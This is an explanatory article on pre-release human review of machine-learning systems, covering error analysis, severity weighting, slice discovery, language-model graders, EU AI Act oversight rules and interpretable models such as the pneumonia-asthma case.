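# How people find failures in machine learning systems before release, and why some go unnoticed

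## What human review before release tries to catch

In machine learning, a developer supplies examples and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes out the rules the finished system follows, so people can't check it simply by reading them and must rely mostly on watching what it does. In human review before release, reviewers look at the system's outputs, its errors and sometimes its inner workings, and try to find anything wrong or dangerous before anyone relies on it. This applies to X-ray classifiers, models that score loan applicants for risk, chatbots, and agents that edit code on their own.

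Developers train a system on one set of examples, the training data, and keep others aside as test data to measure how it performs on inputs it has not seen. They separate the two because a model can do very well on its training data by memorising them. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, reserves the term "testing data" for data used in an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. It calls the data that developers use to tune the training process "validation data".

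A prototype is a version of a system that people are still testing and do not yet rely on. Deployment is the use of the system on real cases after release. A failure is an output or action that is wrong or harmful for the intended use, whether or not the system signals an error. Failures usually produce no error signal. For example, a classifier that mislabels an X-ray returns its label in the same format, and just as fast, as when it is right.

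### Wrong outputs and dangerous ones

Suppose a group of clinics wants software to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A nurse reads the urgent ones within the hour, and the routine ones can wait three days. The developers train a model on old messages and test it on 10,000 others that nurses have labelled.

The first prototype gets 3,000 of the 10,000 messages wrong. Nobody will release it, because errors are obvious on any page of results, and the work lies in finding their causes. A year later, a new prototype gets only 100 wrong, an accuracy of 99%. Ninety-seven of these errors are routine messages marked urgent, and each takes up about two minutes of a nurse's time. The other three are messages marked routine from people who mention in passing that they hit their heads while taking blood thinners, drugs that make bleeding inside the skull more likely. The new prototype is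 far more accurate than the first, but it is also more dangerous because somebody will release it.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, and it doesn't measure how much harm the wrong ones do. A prototype whose 100 errors were all routine messages marked urgent would also score 99%, and its errors would take up about three hours of a nurse's time. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The expected harm per case is the sum, over all kinds of error, of how often each kind occurs times the harm it does. An accuracy of 99% means only that the frequencies add up to 1%. If the clinics receive 200,000 messages a year, three in 10,000 comes to 60 people a year who have a head injury and wait three days.

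Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) criticise test scores of this sort in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, because a system with 99% accuracy may have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%. They trace the problem to three kinds of averaging. First, every case counts the same, so if few test images contain people, errors on people barely change the score. Second, every context counts the same, so a test of a stop-sign detector ignores whether a pedestrian is also in the picture. Third, every error counts the same, although it is much more serious for a self-driving car to misclassify a pedestrian than a can on the street. They accept that a score on unseen data is useful for exposing a model that has merely memorised, but they object that developers stop there, when software engineers have for decades deliberately written tests for unusual and stressful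 conditions.

That paper is an argument and contains no experiment. A year later, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) provided some evidence in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, for which they read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Most of the common measures were insensitive to the type of error. One is the F1 score, which for the clinics would be 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts urgent messages marked urgent, FP routine messages marked urgent, and FN urgent messages marked routine. Swapping FP and FN does not change the score. A prototype that left 97 urgent messages in the slow queue and raised three needless alerts would therefore get the same F1 as the prototype that missed three and raised 97 needless alerts, provided both found the same number of urgent messages. The researchers also had the impression, which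 they did not check with a count, that papers typically gave no concrete examples of a model's behaviour and no analysis of its errors. Research papers serve a different purpose from release reviews, since a paper usually tests whether a learning method is better than its rivals, while a clinic needs to know what will happen in the clinic. The worry is that developers of real products borrow the researchers' habits.

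Weighting errors by severity is a natural fix, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend something close to it, but people can only weight the kinds of error they already know about.

### Four conditions for stopping a failure

People can stop the head-injury failure before release only if it occurs in a case that someone examines, the reviewer recognises it, and the organisation acts on it. If any of these steps fails, the harm depends on whether somebody notices the failure once the system is in use.

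Reviewers may never examine such a case. These cases occur about three times in 10,000 messages, so a test on only 1,000 would have about a three-in-four chance of containing none. The clinics' developers tested on 10,000 messages, and three of the 100 errors were of this kind. But if a busy reviewer reads only 20 of those errors, picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the three is about 49%.

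Suppose the system answers "routine" to a message from a patient who bumped her head on a cupboard yesterday, has a slight headache, and wonders whether to keep taking her tablets. A software engineer reviewing the answer sees a polite question about medication and finds "routine" defensible, but a nurse who knows what the tablets are sees a possible bleed. Even the nurse might miss the error after a long run of harmless ones, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

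Suppose the nurse catches the failure and reports it. The developers could add a rule that sends every message from a patient on blood thinners straight to a nurse, or they could delay the release. But if the contract requires 98% accuracy and the prototype has 99%, they could just as easily list the three messages as known issues for the next version and, without hiding anything, release the system with the failure in it.

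After release, if the software marks a routine message urgent, a nurse opens it within the hour and sees the mistake. But an urgent message marked routine sits in a queue while the patient gets worse and goes to another hospital's emergency department, where no one knows the message exists. Unless the clinics sample the slow queue or check what happened to patients, their records will contain many needless alerts and hardly any dangerous delays. The messages may also change over time, so that they no longer resemble the test data (distribution shift).

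Review stops a failure only if someone examines a case that shows it, recognises the failure, and gets the organisation to act, so the chances of these steps multiply. Suppose reviewers examine such a case 50% of the time, recognise the failure in 60% of those cases, and get the organisation to act on 80% of the failures they recognise. Review would then stop the failure 24% of the time. Recognising the failure in every case they examined would raise this only to 40%, because they would still not examine half the cases and the organisation would still not act on 20% of the failures they recognised.

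### The missing answer key

The clinics could list the model's 100 errors only because nurses had labelled all 10,000 messages. If the labels had come from the receptionists who first sorted the messages, and a receptionist had marked the one about the bumped head as routine, the model's output would have matched the label and counted as correct. Reviewers reading through the errors would not have found it. Models can also learn misleading patterns from accurate records, as when a model of pneumonia risk learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

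Answer keys in real projects come from mixed sources. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) drew part of its key from the decisions of working contract reviewers, but the software that loaded those decisions flipped some of them. Another part scored the quality of code in 54 directories. People scored 15 of these, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 of the human scores on average scored the other 39. The paper argues against trusting models in that role, but explains that there would otherwise have been no benchmark.

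Often there is no answer key. If the clinics' software also drafts a reply to each patient, thousands of different replies would be acceptable, and nobody has a list of them. A reviewer reads each draft and decides whether it is acceptable, and those decisions determine the system's score. If the reviewer passes a bad draft, the score rises, and nobody can find the mistake by comparing the decision with a key.

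*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) is a case study of a public-sector system that sorted proposals by theme. One person involved had hoped the system would be right most of the time, but conceded that nobody had set a figure. Staff who knew the subject checked whether example proposals belonged to their themes, and sometimes several people looked at a sample. None of this became a standard for deciding that the system was ready, and nobody evaluated the system in use either. One project cannot show how common this is, but nothing about it seems unusual.

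AI graders, which are models that label another model's outputs as acceptable or not, can badly distort a measurement when they have no answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on questions about a type of solar cell. A computer could work out the answers, so the researchers could give a grader the key or withhold it. With the key, Anthropic's model Claude Opus agreed with the computed result on 99.4% of 4,530 answers and accepted 0.1% of the wrong ones. Graders that saw only the question and the answer agreed with the computed result 84.9%, 55.2% and 49.2% of the time. In the worst of these results, the grader accepted 58% of the wrong answers and put the share of right answers at about 62%, while the study's error rates imply that the true share was about 20%.

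The study was not designed to measure whether a human expert would do much better, but there is a general reason to expect trouble. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer can only solve the problem again and compare: "to grade, one must first be able to answer". This would be too strong as a rule for all judging, because many people can check a finished sudoku they could not have solved, and a reviewer can run the code or call a specialist. The paper therefore limits its model to questions with a single answer, where the judge has neither a scoring guide nor outside evidence. The hypothesis is plausible within those limits, and if it holds, people would have difficulty reviewing a system that knows more than they do.

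### Review before release and supervision in use

The nurse who reads through test errors before release is judging the software. She can take days over it, and her findings may lead the clinics to change or abandon the software. After release, a nurse who moves a message out of the slow queue because its label looks wrong corrects only that decision. This helps one patient, but the software will make the same mistake again unless she tells somebody.

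In most laws and most research, "human oversight" means the latter activity, supervision in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the AI Act on human oversight, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". They must be able to understand the system's limits, override an output and stop the system. Testing before release is covered in the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, which requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, which matters because the clinics' prototype would pass a bare threshold of 98% accuracy. These rules are not yet in force. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they apply from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August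 2028 for those inside regulated products.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) similarly defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from research on such arrangements that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He proposes instead that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before adopting it. This is a form of review before release, which he calls "institutional oversight" to distinguish it from human oversight.

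Researchers who are more hopeful about supervision also mostly limit it to systems in use. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as the supervision of a system, excluding engineering decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it by risks "in the use of an AI system", though they include developers who watch a deployed system over many cases and retrain it when it drifts. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also consider only systems in operation. They distinguish a gate, a person without whom no decision is issued, from a switch, a person who can stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that oversight can take place at other stages of a system's life but focuses on operation because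 laws increasingly require it there.

Some rules require people to review a system before release, usually under another name. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a federal project above the lowest impact level must undergo peer review and publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists its checks "before launching into production" under quality assurance.

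The difference in wording matters when someone cites research on "human oversight" as evidence about review before release. Much of Green's evidence concerns officials who make decisions with an algorithm's recommendation in front of them, and who tend to defer to it or override it in the wrong places. A reviewer with a list of known errors isn't drawn into either mistake, because the list already establishes that the outputs are wrong. Without the list, the reviewer is in nearly the same position as the officials, with a plausible output to accept or reject and little else to go on.

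## Examining errors on the test data

Error analysis means finding out what a system's errors on the test data have in common, how much harm they would do, and which ones the developers must fix before release. Suppose the clinics test a prototype from midway through the project, and it gets 9,600 of the 10,000 messages right. Its accuracy is 96%, and the reviewers have 400 errors to explain.

Reading all 400 would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each, so the reviewers draw 100 at random, since the first 100 in the file might all come from one clinic. They read each message in full beside the model's answer and the nurses' label, and write a line on what seems to have gone wrong. After a few dozen, they start grouping these notes into types. Then they count the errors of each type and multiply by the harm one such error does. The table shows an invented result, in which one point of harm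 is the two minutes a nurse loses to a needless alert.

| What went wrong | Errors in the sample | Cost of each | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming word in a harmless message ("no more chest pain"), marked urgent | 49 | 1 | 49 | Leave for the next version |
| Urgent message from a relative of the patient, marked routine | 20 | 40 | 800 | Collect more such messages and retrain |
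| Request for a repeat prescription, marked urgent | 18 | 1 | 18 | Leave for the next version |
| Model right, nurses' label wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 | Correct the labels |
| Head injury on blood thinners, marked routine | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Block the release |

The rarest type of error accounts for more points than all the others combined. The figure of 5,000 points is a guess, but anything above 800 would keep that row at the top, so the clinics don't need to agree on the exact number. They delay the release until a rule sends every message from a patient on blood thinners to a nurse. The 12 wrong labels are harmless, but others like them may have kept real errors off the list.

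The reviewers could easily have missed the head injury. If three of the 400 errors are of this kind, a random sample of 100 has a 42% chance of containing none. A safer method would be to read every urgent message that the model marked routine and sample only from the needless alerts.

Finding the cause of an error takes more thought than counting errors. Chen, Zhao and Xu interviewed engineers for *HiBug2* (2025), a tool for finding weaknesses in image models, and sorted common errors into two groups. Some come from the data, for example when a kind of case is rare in training or a misleading pattern in the training data predicts the answer. Others come from the difficulty of the task, as when one object hides another or the image is too coarse. This distinction helps engineers choose a fix. More training messages from relatives may correct the errors on such messages, but more data won't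 help with a message that reads only "it's worse today", which a nurse couldn't sort without phoning the patient.

### How people weigh misses

The costs in the table come from human judgement. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied how people judge missed detections. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants watched ten-image sequences of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the mistakes. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI detected everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight.

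Danger affected the ratings most. When the AI missed somebody who was hard to see, the rating averaged 36 if that person was in the train's path and less than 40 metres away, but 82 if the person was far off and clear of the tracks. Participants rated this way even though an instruction video had told them that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. How often the AI missed somebody affected the ratings less. The average was 69 when it missed somebody in two of the ten images and 56 when it did so in three, but no lower than 56 when it did so in all ten.

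In a second experiment, 33 new participants gave false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest, an average rating of 79, and misses 65. This fits the consequences, since a false alarm may delay a train and a miss may kill someone. When the missed person was away from the tracks, participants rated the miss lower only if the person was close to the train. A third group of 33 saw both mistakes in the same sequences. The added false alarm lowered the rating for a miss by only six points, although false alarms alone had lowered ratings by 16 in the second experiment.

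Müller concludes that evaluators may replace the assigned task of detecting people with the larger one of avoiding collisions. This is reasonable if they are deciding whether to let a train run. It becomes a problem if someone later treats their ratings as a measure of the detector and asks its developers to fix a fault in another component. Recording each error's type and severity in separate columns avoids this confusion, and the severity can be multiplied by frequency afterwards. The participants were laypeople, and Müller expects that railway experts might put even more weight on danger.

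### Slices that disappear in an average

In the clinics' table, 20 of the 100 sampled errors were on messages from relatives. The reviewers need to know what share of all messages relatives wrote before they can tell whether the model is less accurate on those messages. If relatives wrote 20% of all messages, the model would be as accurate on theirs as on the rest.

Suppose that relatives wrote 200 of the 10,000 test messages and the model got 120 of them right. These messages form a slice, which is a subset of cases with something in common. Accuracy on this slice is 60%, and it contains 80 of the 400 errors although it makes up only 2% of the messages. The other 9,800 messages contain 320 errors, so accuracy on them is 96.7%. The slice therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between versions. But a relative's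 message has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer, about 12 times the rate for other messages.

Once somebody suspects that relatives' messages are a problem, this calculation takes minutes. Finding a slice that nobody has labelled is much harder. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain such unrecognised subsets. Its most worrying example involved a model trained on 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist read the model's errors on pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a common treatment. The model had apparently learned a spurious correlation, using the treatment as a sign of the disease.

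A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test data by whether a drain was present, and 80% had one. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

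A radiologist can also list the subtypes of a disease in advance and label the test cases accordingly. When the researchers did this for a model that detects hip fractures, it caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test data contained just 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four, but the difference was statistically significant. This approach takes a lot of labelling and finds failures only in subsets that somebody thought to list. Reading through the errors can reveal an unexpected problem, like the chest drains, but only if the reader notices the pattern, and a rare subset may produce too few errors to form one.

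A large difference in performance between groups of test images need not block a release. On X-rays of limbs, a model had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease, which was marked in the original labels in only 60% of cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the difference was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is seldom unexpected and rarely causes sudden complications.

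According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, testing on subsets of the test data is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers can easily test only subsets defined by recorded attributes, such as age, sex or make of scanner, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to these attributes.

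### Searching for slices automatically

Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of errors that nobody has labelled. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content tend to get similar numbers. The algorithm uses these numbers as coordinates, so that each image is a point, and searches for clusters of points where errors are frequent. A person then looks at the images in each cluster and tries to identify what they have in common.

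Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases, using k-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. They compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. On the limb X-rays, the same method separated almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, including differences in how a machine took the image. If those differences cause errors, the affected images may be scattered among the normal ones.

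Even a good cluster helps only if people interpret it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object, including giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind they used 12 slices: four from each of two leading algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and four random batches of errors as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students who knew some machine learning each saw 12 of the 60 slices, with 20 images per slice, and did not know which method had produced them. For each slice, the students described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza, and marked the images that matched. Three students judged each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

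The researchers then checked the hypotheses, which few earlier studies had done. They gathered up to 40 images that matched each description, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough images to check 136 hypotheses. Of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's slices and 35% for the random batches. Only the difference between Domino and the random batches was statistically significant.

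About two in three of the students' explanations were wrong by the study's standard, which is a reason for caution about ordinary error analysis, where reviewers read a random batch of errors and name causes. The comparison is rough, because reviewers can sort a batch into several types, while the students had to cover as many of the 20 images as they could with one description.

In the study, hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the images clearly fit them. Among hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, against 61% of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms, because they search for errors, return an unrepresentative part of a group. For example, an algorithm might return 20 photographs of stop signs in snow that the model got wrong and leave out 300 that it got right, so anyone who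 saw only the 20 would think the snow caused the errors.

The students also interpreted the same slices differently. All three agreed on only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from these disagreements by discussing the competing hypotheses. The team would still have to test each hypothesis, as the clinics did with relatives' messages, by collecting all the cases that fit the description, including those the model got right, and measuring accuracy on them.

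### Descriptions written by language models

Several recent tools use language models to describe the slices. Domino's older method, according to *CB-SLICE* (2026), takes a list of ready-made descriptions and picks the one whose embedding best matches the slice. Chen and colleagues point out that such descriptions can be useless, for example "a photo of setup by banana".

HiBug2 reverses the order and starts with the descriptions. A GPT model proposes attributes such as pose, background and lighting, and the tool tags every image with them. It then searches for combinations of tags on which accuracy is low, so each slice comes with a description. Because the number of combinations grows very fast as attributes are added, the tool limits the search by dropping any combination with fewer than ten images. At the clinics, that rule would have dropped patients with head injuries who were taking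 blood thinners, because there were only three of them in 10,000 cases.

In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of this sort with six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving. The tool clusters an object detector's errors and has language models exchange questions and answers about the images, then write an explanation. Each participant explored it for half an hour. They found, for instance, that a car detector often mistook motorcycles for cars, and noticed cases where the label was wrong and the detector was right. They liked the tool overall, but two said its explanations could be superficial. Some explanations were also false. The tool attributed one group of a dog detector's errors to mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the towels and pillows partly covered the dogs.

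One participant suspected that the car detector had trouble with snow and searched for it. The resulting group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars, and the tool reported that the detector had found only 27% of the cars, which implies just three correct detections. The tool counts a correct detection only if its embedding lies close to those of the errors, so the figure may leave out many cars that the detector found in snow. Other groups of errors helped the researchers improve a person detector. They retrained it on images resembling eight groups that participants had saved, and its average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 0.75 to 0.79. Further training on the original data lowered it to 0.73.

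The tool in *GH-ESD* (2025), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, checks its own descriptions of possible failures. A language model proposes the descriptions, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and a second model scores how well each object fits them. The tool keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit gets closer. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend. To test the tool, three senior researchers studied the errors of five models and defined 42 types of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples. On object detection, 74% of the tool's 102 descriptions matched one of the researchers' types, and together they covered 90% of those types. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched one of the types, and together they covered 71% of the types.

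This test may favour the new tool for two reasons. Google's Gemini both wrote the tool's descriptions and judged whether they matched. The researchers also removed every error that fell outside their own types, so the test measures how well a tool recovers failures that people had already found. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook failures that are rare in the test data.

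Most of this research concerns images, though *BehaviorBox* (2025) applies slice finding to language models. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers of toxic comments, which may do badly on comments about a particular group of people. In their method, an algorithm picks errors that probably belong together, and a person checks whether they do. On several slices, the method reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

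### Choosing a few cases for a user to check

Sometimes there are no labelled test data, because only one person can judge the outputs. If a program sorts a woman's email into folders, only she knows where each message belongs, and she will not check thousands. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) looked for the best 5 to 25 cases to show such a user. One method picks the cases where the classifier gives its own answer the lowest probability. Another picks those least like the training data. A third picks messages with the fewest of the 20 words most useful for classification.

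The researchers tested the methods on newsgroup posts, news stories and emails, using existing labels to count failures. All three methods found more failures than random choice, and ranking by low confidence did best in five of six combinations of data and algorithm. One news classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of cases, but 63% of the cases chosen by low confidence were failures. A user who checked 20 cases chosen this way would find about 13 failures, compared with fewer than one on average in a random 20. This would not mean that the classifier is usually wrong, because the method selects cases where the classifier has low confidence. Choosing typical examples, as users might do by instinct, was usually no better than random choice, because even poor classifiers get typical cases right.

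Ranking by low confidence puts confident errors at the end of the list, where they are easily missed. A classifier's confidence comes from the same learned patterns as its answer, so a misleading pattern can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose the clinics' software gives "routine" a probability of 97% for the message about the bumped head. A nurse who checks the 25 least certain answers will never reach it. Groce and colleagues call these errors surprise failures (they are unknown unknowns if nobody had thought to test for them). At high levels of confidence, ranking by low confidence found none. Picking the cases least like the training data found significantly more surprise failures than random choice in three of the six combinations, probably because it selects unusual cases, whereas ranking by low confidence selects ambiguous ones.

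The researchers then gave 48 people, none of them computer science students, ten minutes with each of four versions of a program that sorted messages by topic. Each set of 200 messages contained about 30 errors. People found an average of 12.2 errors when the program pointed out low-confidence cases, 10.3 when it pointed out cases unlike the training data, 10.0 when it pointed out messages with few helpful words, and 6.5 without guidance. In the three guided versions, the program also copied each judgement to similar messages with the same label, so an average of 55 judgements covered 117 messages. However, about 8% of the copied approvals were wrong, which left roughly four errors per session marked correct without anyone having checked them.

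One of the hardest errors to find was a short question about a missionary aviation group, which the classifier had filed under computers with high confidence. Nineteen of 23 people found it when the program pointed out messages with few helpful words, but only nine of 24 did when it pointed out low-confidence cases. Groce and colleagues suggest combining the methods. They also treated every failure as equally serious, which the clinics could not do. A nurse with time to check 25 messages should include some chosen by each method and take most of them from the slow queue, because a mistake there can be fatal.

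## Examining what the model has learned

Error analysis can't expose a misleading pattern that appears in both the training and test data, because outputs based on the pattern match the test labels. Reviewers may still find the pattern if they can see what the model has learned.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe this work in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, which means that in 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact about a patient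 a weight and adds up the weights, had an AUC of 0.77.

The project also tested a program that produced readable rules but was less accurate than the network. One of its rules, which surprised everybody, was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors, when asked, thought this was probably a true pattern in the records. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help early. Because of this prompt, intensive treatment, they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

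Test data from the same hospitals could not reveal the problem. Suppose 1,000 of the test patients had asthma, and 50 of them died despite intensive care, although 200 would have died at home. The records contain only the 50 deaths, so a model that gives these patients a 5% risk matches the test data. A model that gave them a 20% risk would be safer, but its AUC would be lower because it would rank many asthma patients who survived as higher risk than other patients who died.

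The researchers could have corrected what the network had learned about asthma by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment and done unusually well, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers instead used models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

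The project gave up nine percentage points of correctly ranked pairs on one dataset, and about two on another, to avoid dangers that nobody had demonstrated. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the AUC came from the same records as the asthma rule, and part of the network's lead may have come from other patterns of that kind.

Caruana points out that the asthma rule is useful for some purposes. An insurance company would better forecast how much money to set aside for patients' care with a model that includes it. The rule becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets the care, and a test score doesn't measure how a model will be used.

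### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. If p is the predicted probability of death, and x₁, x₂ and so on are facts about the patient, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The left side is the log odds of death. On the right, β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. In logistic regression, every f is a straight line. Because the terms are only added together, a reader can look at the curve for age without considering the others. The researchers' version also had ten terms that each depended on two facts, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as heat maps.

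The average patient's risk is about 10%, or −2.2 in log odds. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if all the other terms are zero. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another point, which raises it to about 30% or more.

The term for asthma has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for everyone else, and a doctor can easily see that asthma lowers the score. Without changing the other terms, the doctor can set this one to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or make it positive. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem. The likely reason is that a retrained model could partly identify the same patients from wheezing and other findings in their records.

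Caruana and colleagues tested the additive model on the project's other dataset, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. Its AUC of 0.857 made it about as accurate as the old networks, while logistic regression scored 0.843. It had learned the asthma pattern again. Its charts also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two suspect patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Caruana later added heart disease. Patients with these conditions, like those with asthma, may get care earlier and get more of it. Caruana believes that the old network had learned the same patterns, which would justify the decision to reject it, but nobody could look inside the network to check.

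Other charts revealed oddities in the records. The model barely distinguished between heart rates from 40 to 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. Predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86, and fell after 100. Retirement or a change of health insurance might explain the jump at 67, but the researchers could not be sure because the curves show only correlations.

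Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use. His estimate is an impression from long experience, not a count. It fits the pneumonia records, where four suspect patterns turned up among 46 facts.

A model with thousands of terms is much harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built one that predicted hospital readmissions from 3,956 facts about each patient, and they examined only the six most influential terms for each of three patients. They recommend sorting a large model's terms by several measures of importance, including the largest effect a term can have on any one patient. This would help keep a rare but dangerous term near the top of the list.

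### Editing out a true pattern

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present a tool for reshaping the curves of an additive model on screen. Working with a physician, they used it on the pneumonia model to remove the effect of asthma, smooth out the jump in risk at 86, and raise the curve for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger ones. The edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample and turned correct predictions of survival into false alarms for two of them.

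Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original curve may have been right, because people who live past 100 may have genes that help them recover. If so, the edit removed a true pattern. The team made it anyway because giving a robust centenarian unneeded care would do much less harm than withholding care from a frail one, who may die without it.

Another physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician flattened a slight dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104°F, which perhaps appeared because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The team also smoothed out small fluctuations in the risk curve for fast breathing rates, but did not replace the curve with a straight line. It had a long level stretch at rates common in asthma and bronchiolitis, which rarely call for sepsis treatment,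 and a straight line might have erased that real signal.

Experts can disagree about such choices. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model predicted a lower chance of repayment for people with hardly any debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense because these people have little experience with loans. Two of those five still removed the pattern, one of them arguing that having no debt should not count against people. Of the other three, one kept the pattern and one wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that anyone behind the model could "just add whatever relationship they want".

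Wang and colleagues reply that their tool recalculates accuracy after every edit, overall and for subgroups, and records each change so that others can question or undo it. They concede that this will not stop every biased or malicious edit. The accuracy figures are also least useful for the most important disputes, because removing a pattern that is true in the records tends to lower accuracy on those records, whether the pattern is harmless or would lead to deaths among people with asthma. Telling which requires knowing what care the patients received. The record of edits seems the better safeguard. An opaque network may contain the same patterns, but later reviewers cannot see them or ask who decided to keep them.

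### Explaining models that nobody can read

Additive models suit inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or temperature. A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, so developers usually classify images with neural networks and apply explanation methods afterwards. One method produces a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the output. Another measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. A third ranks the training examples by their influence on a particular output.

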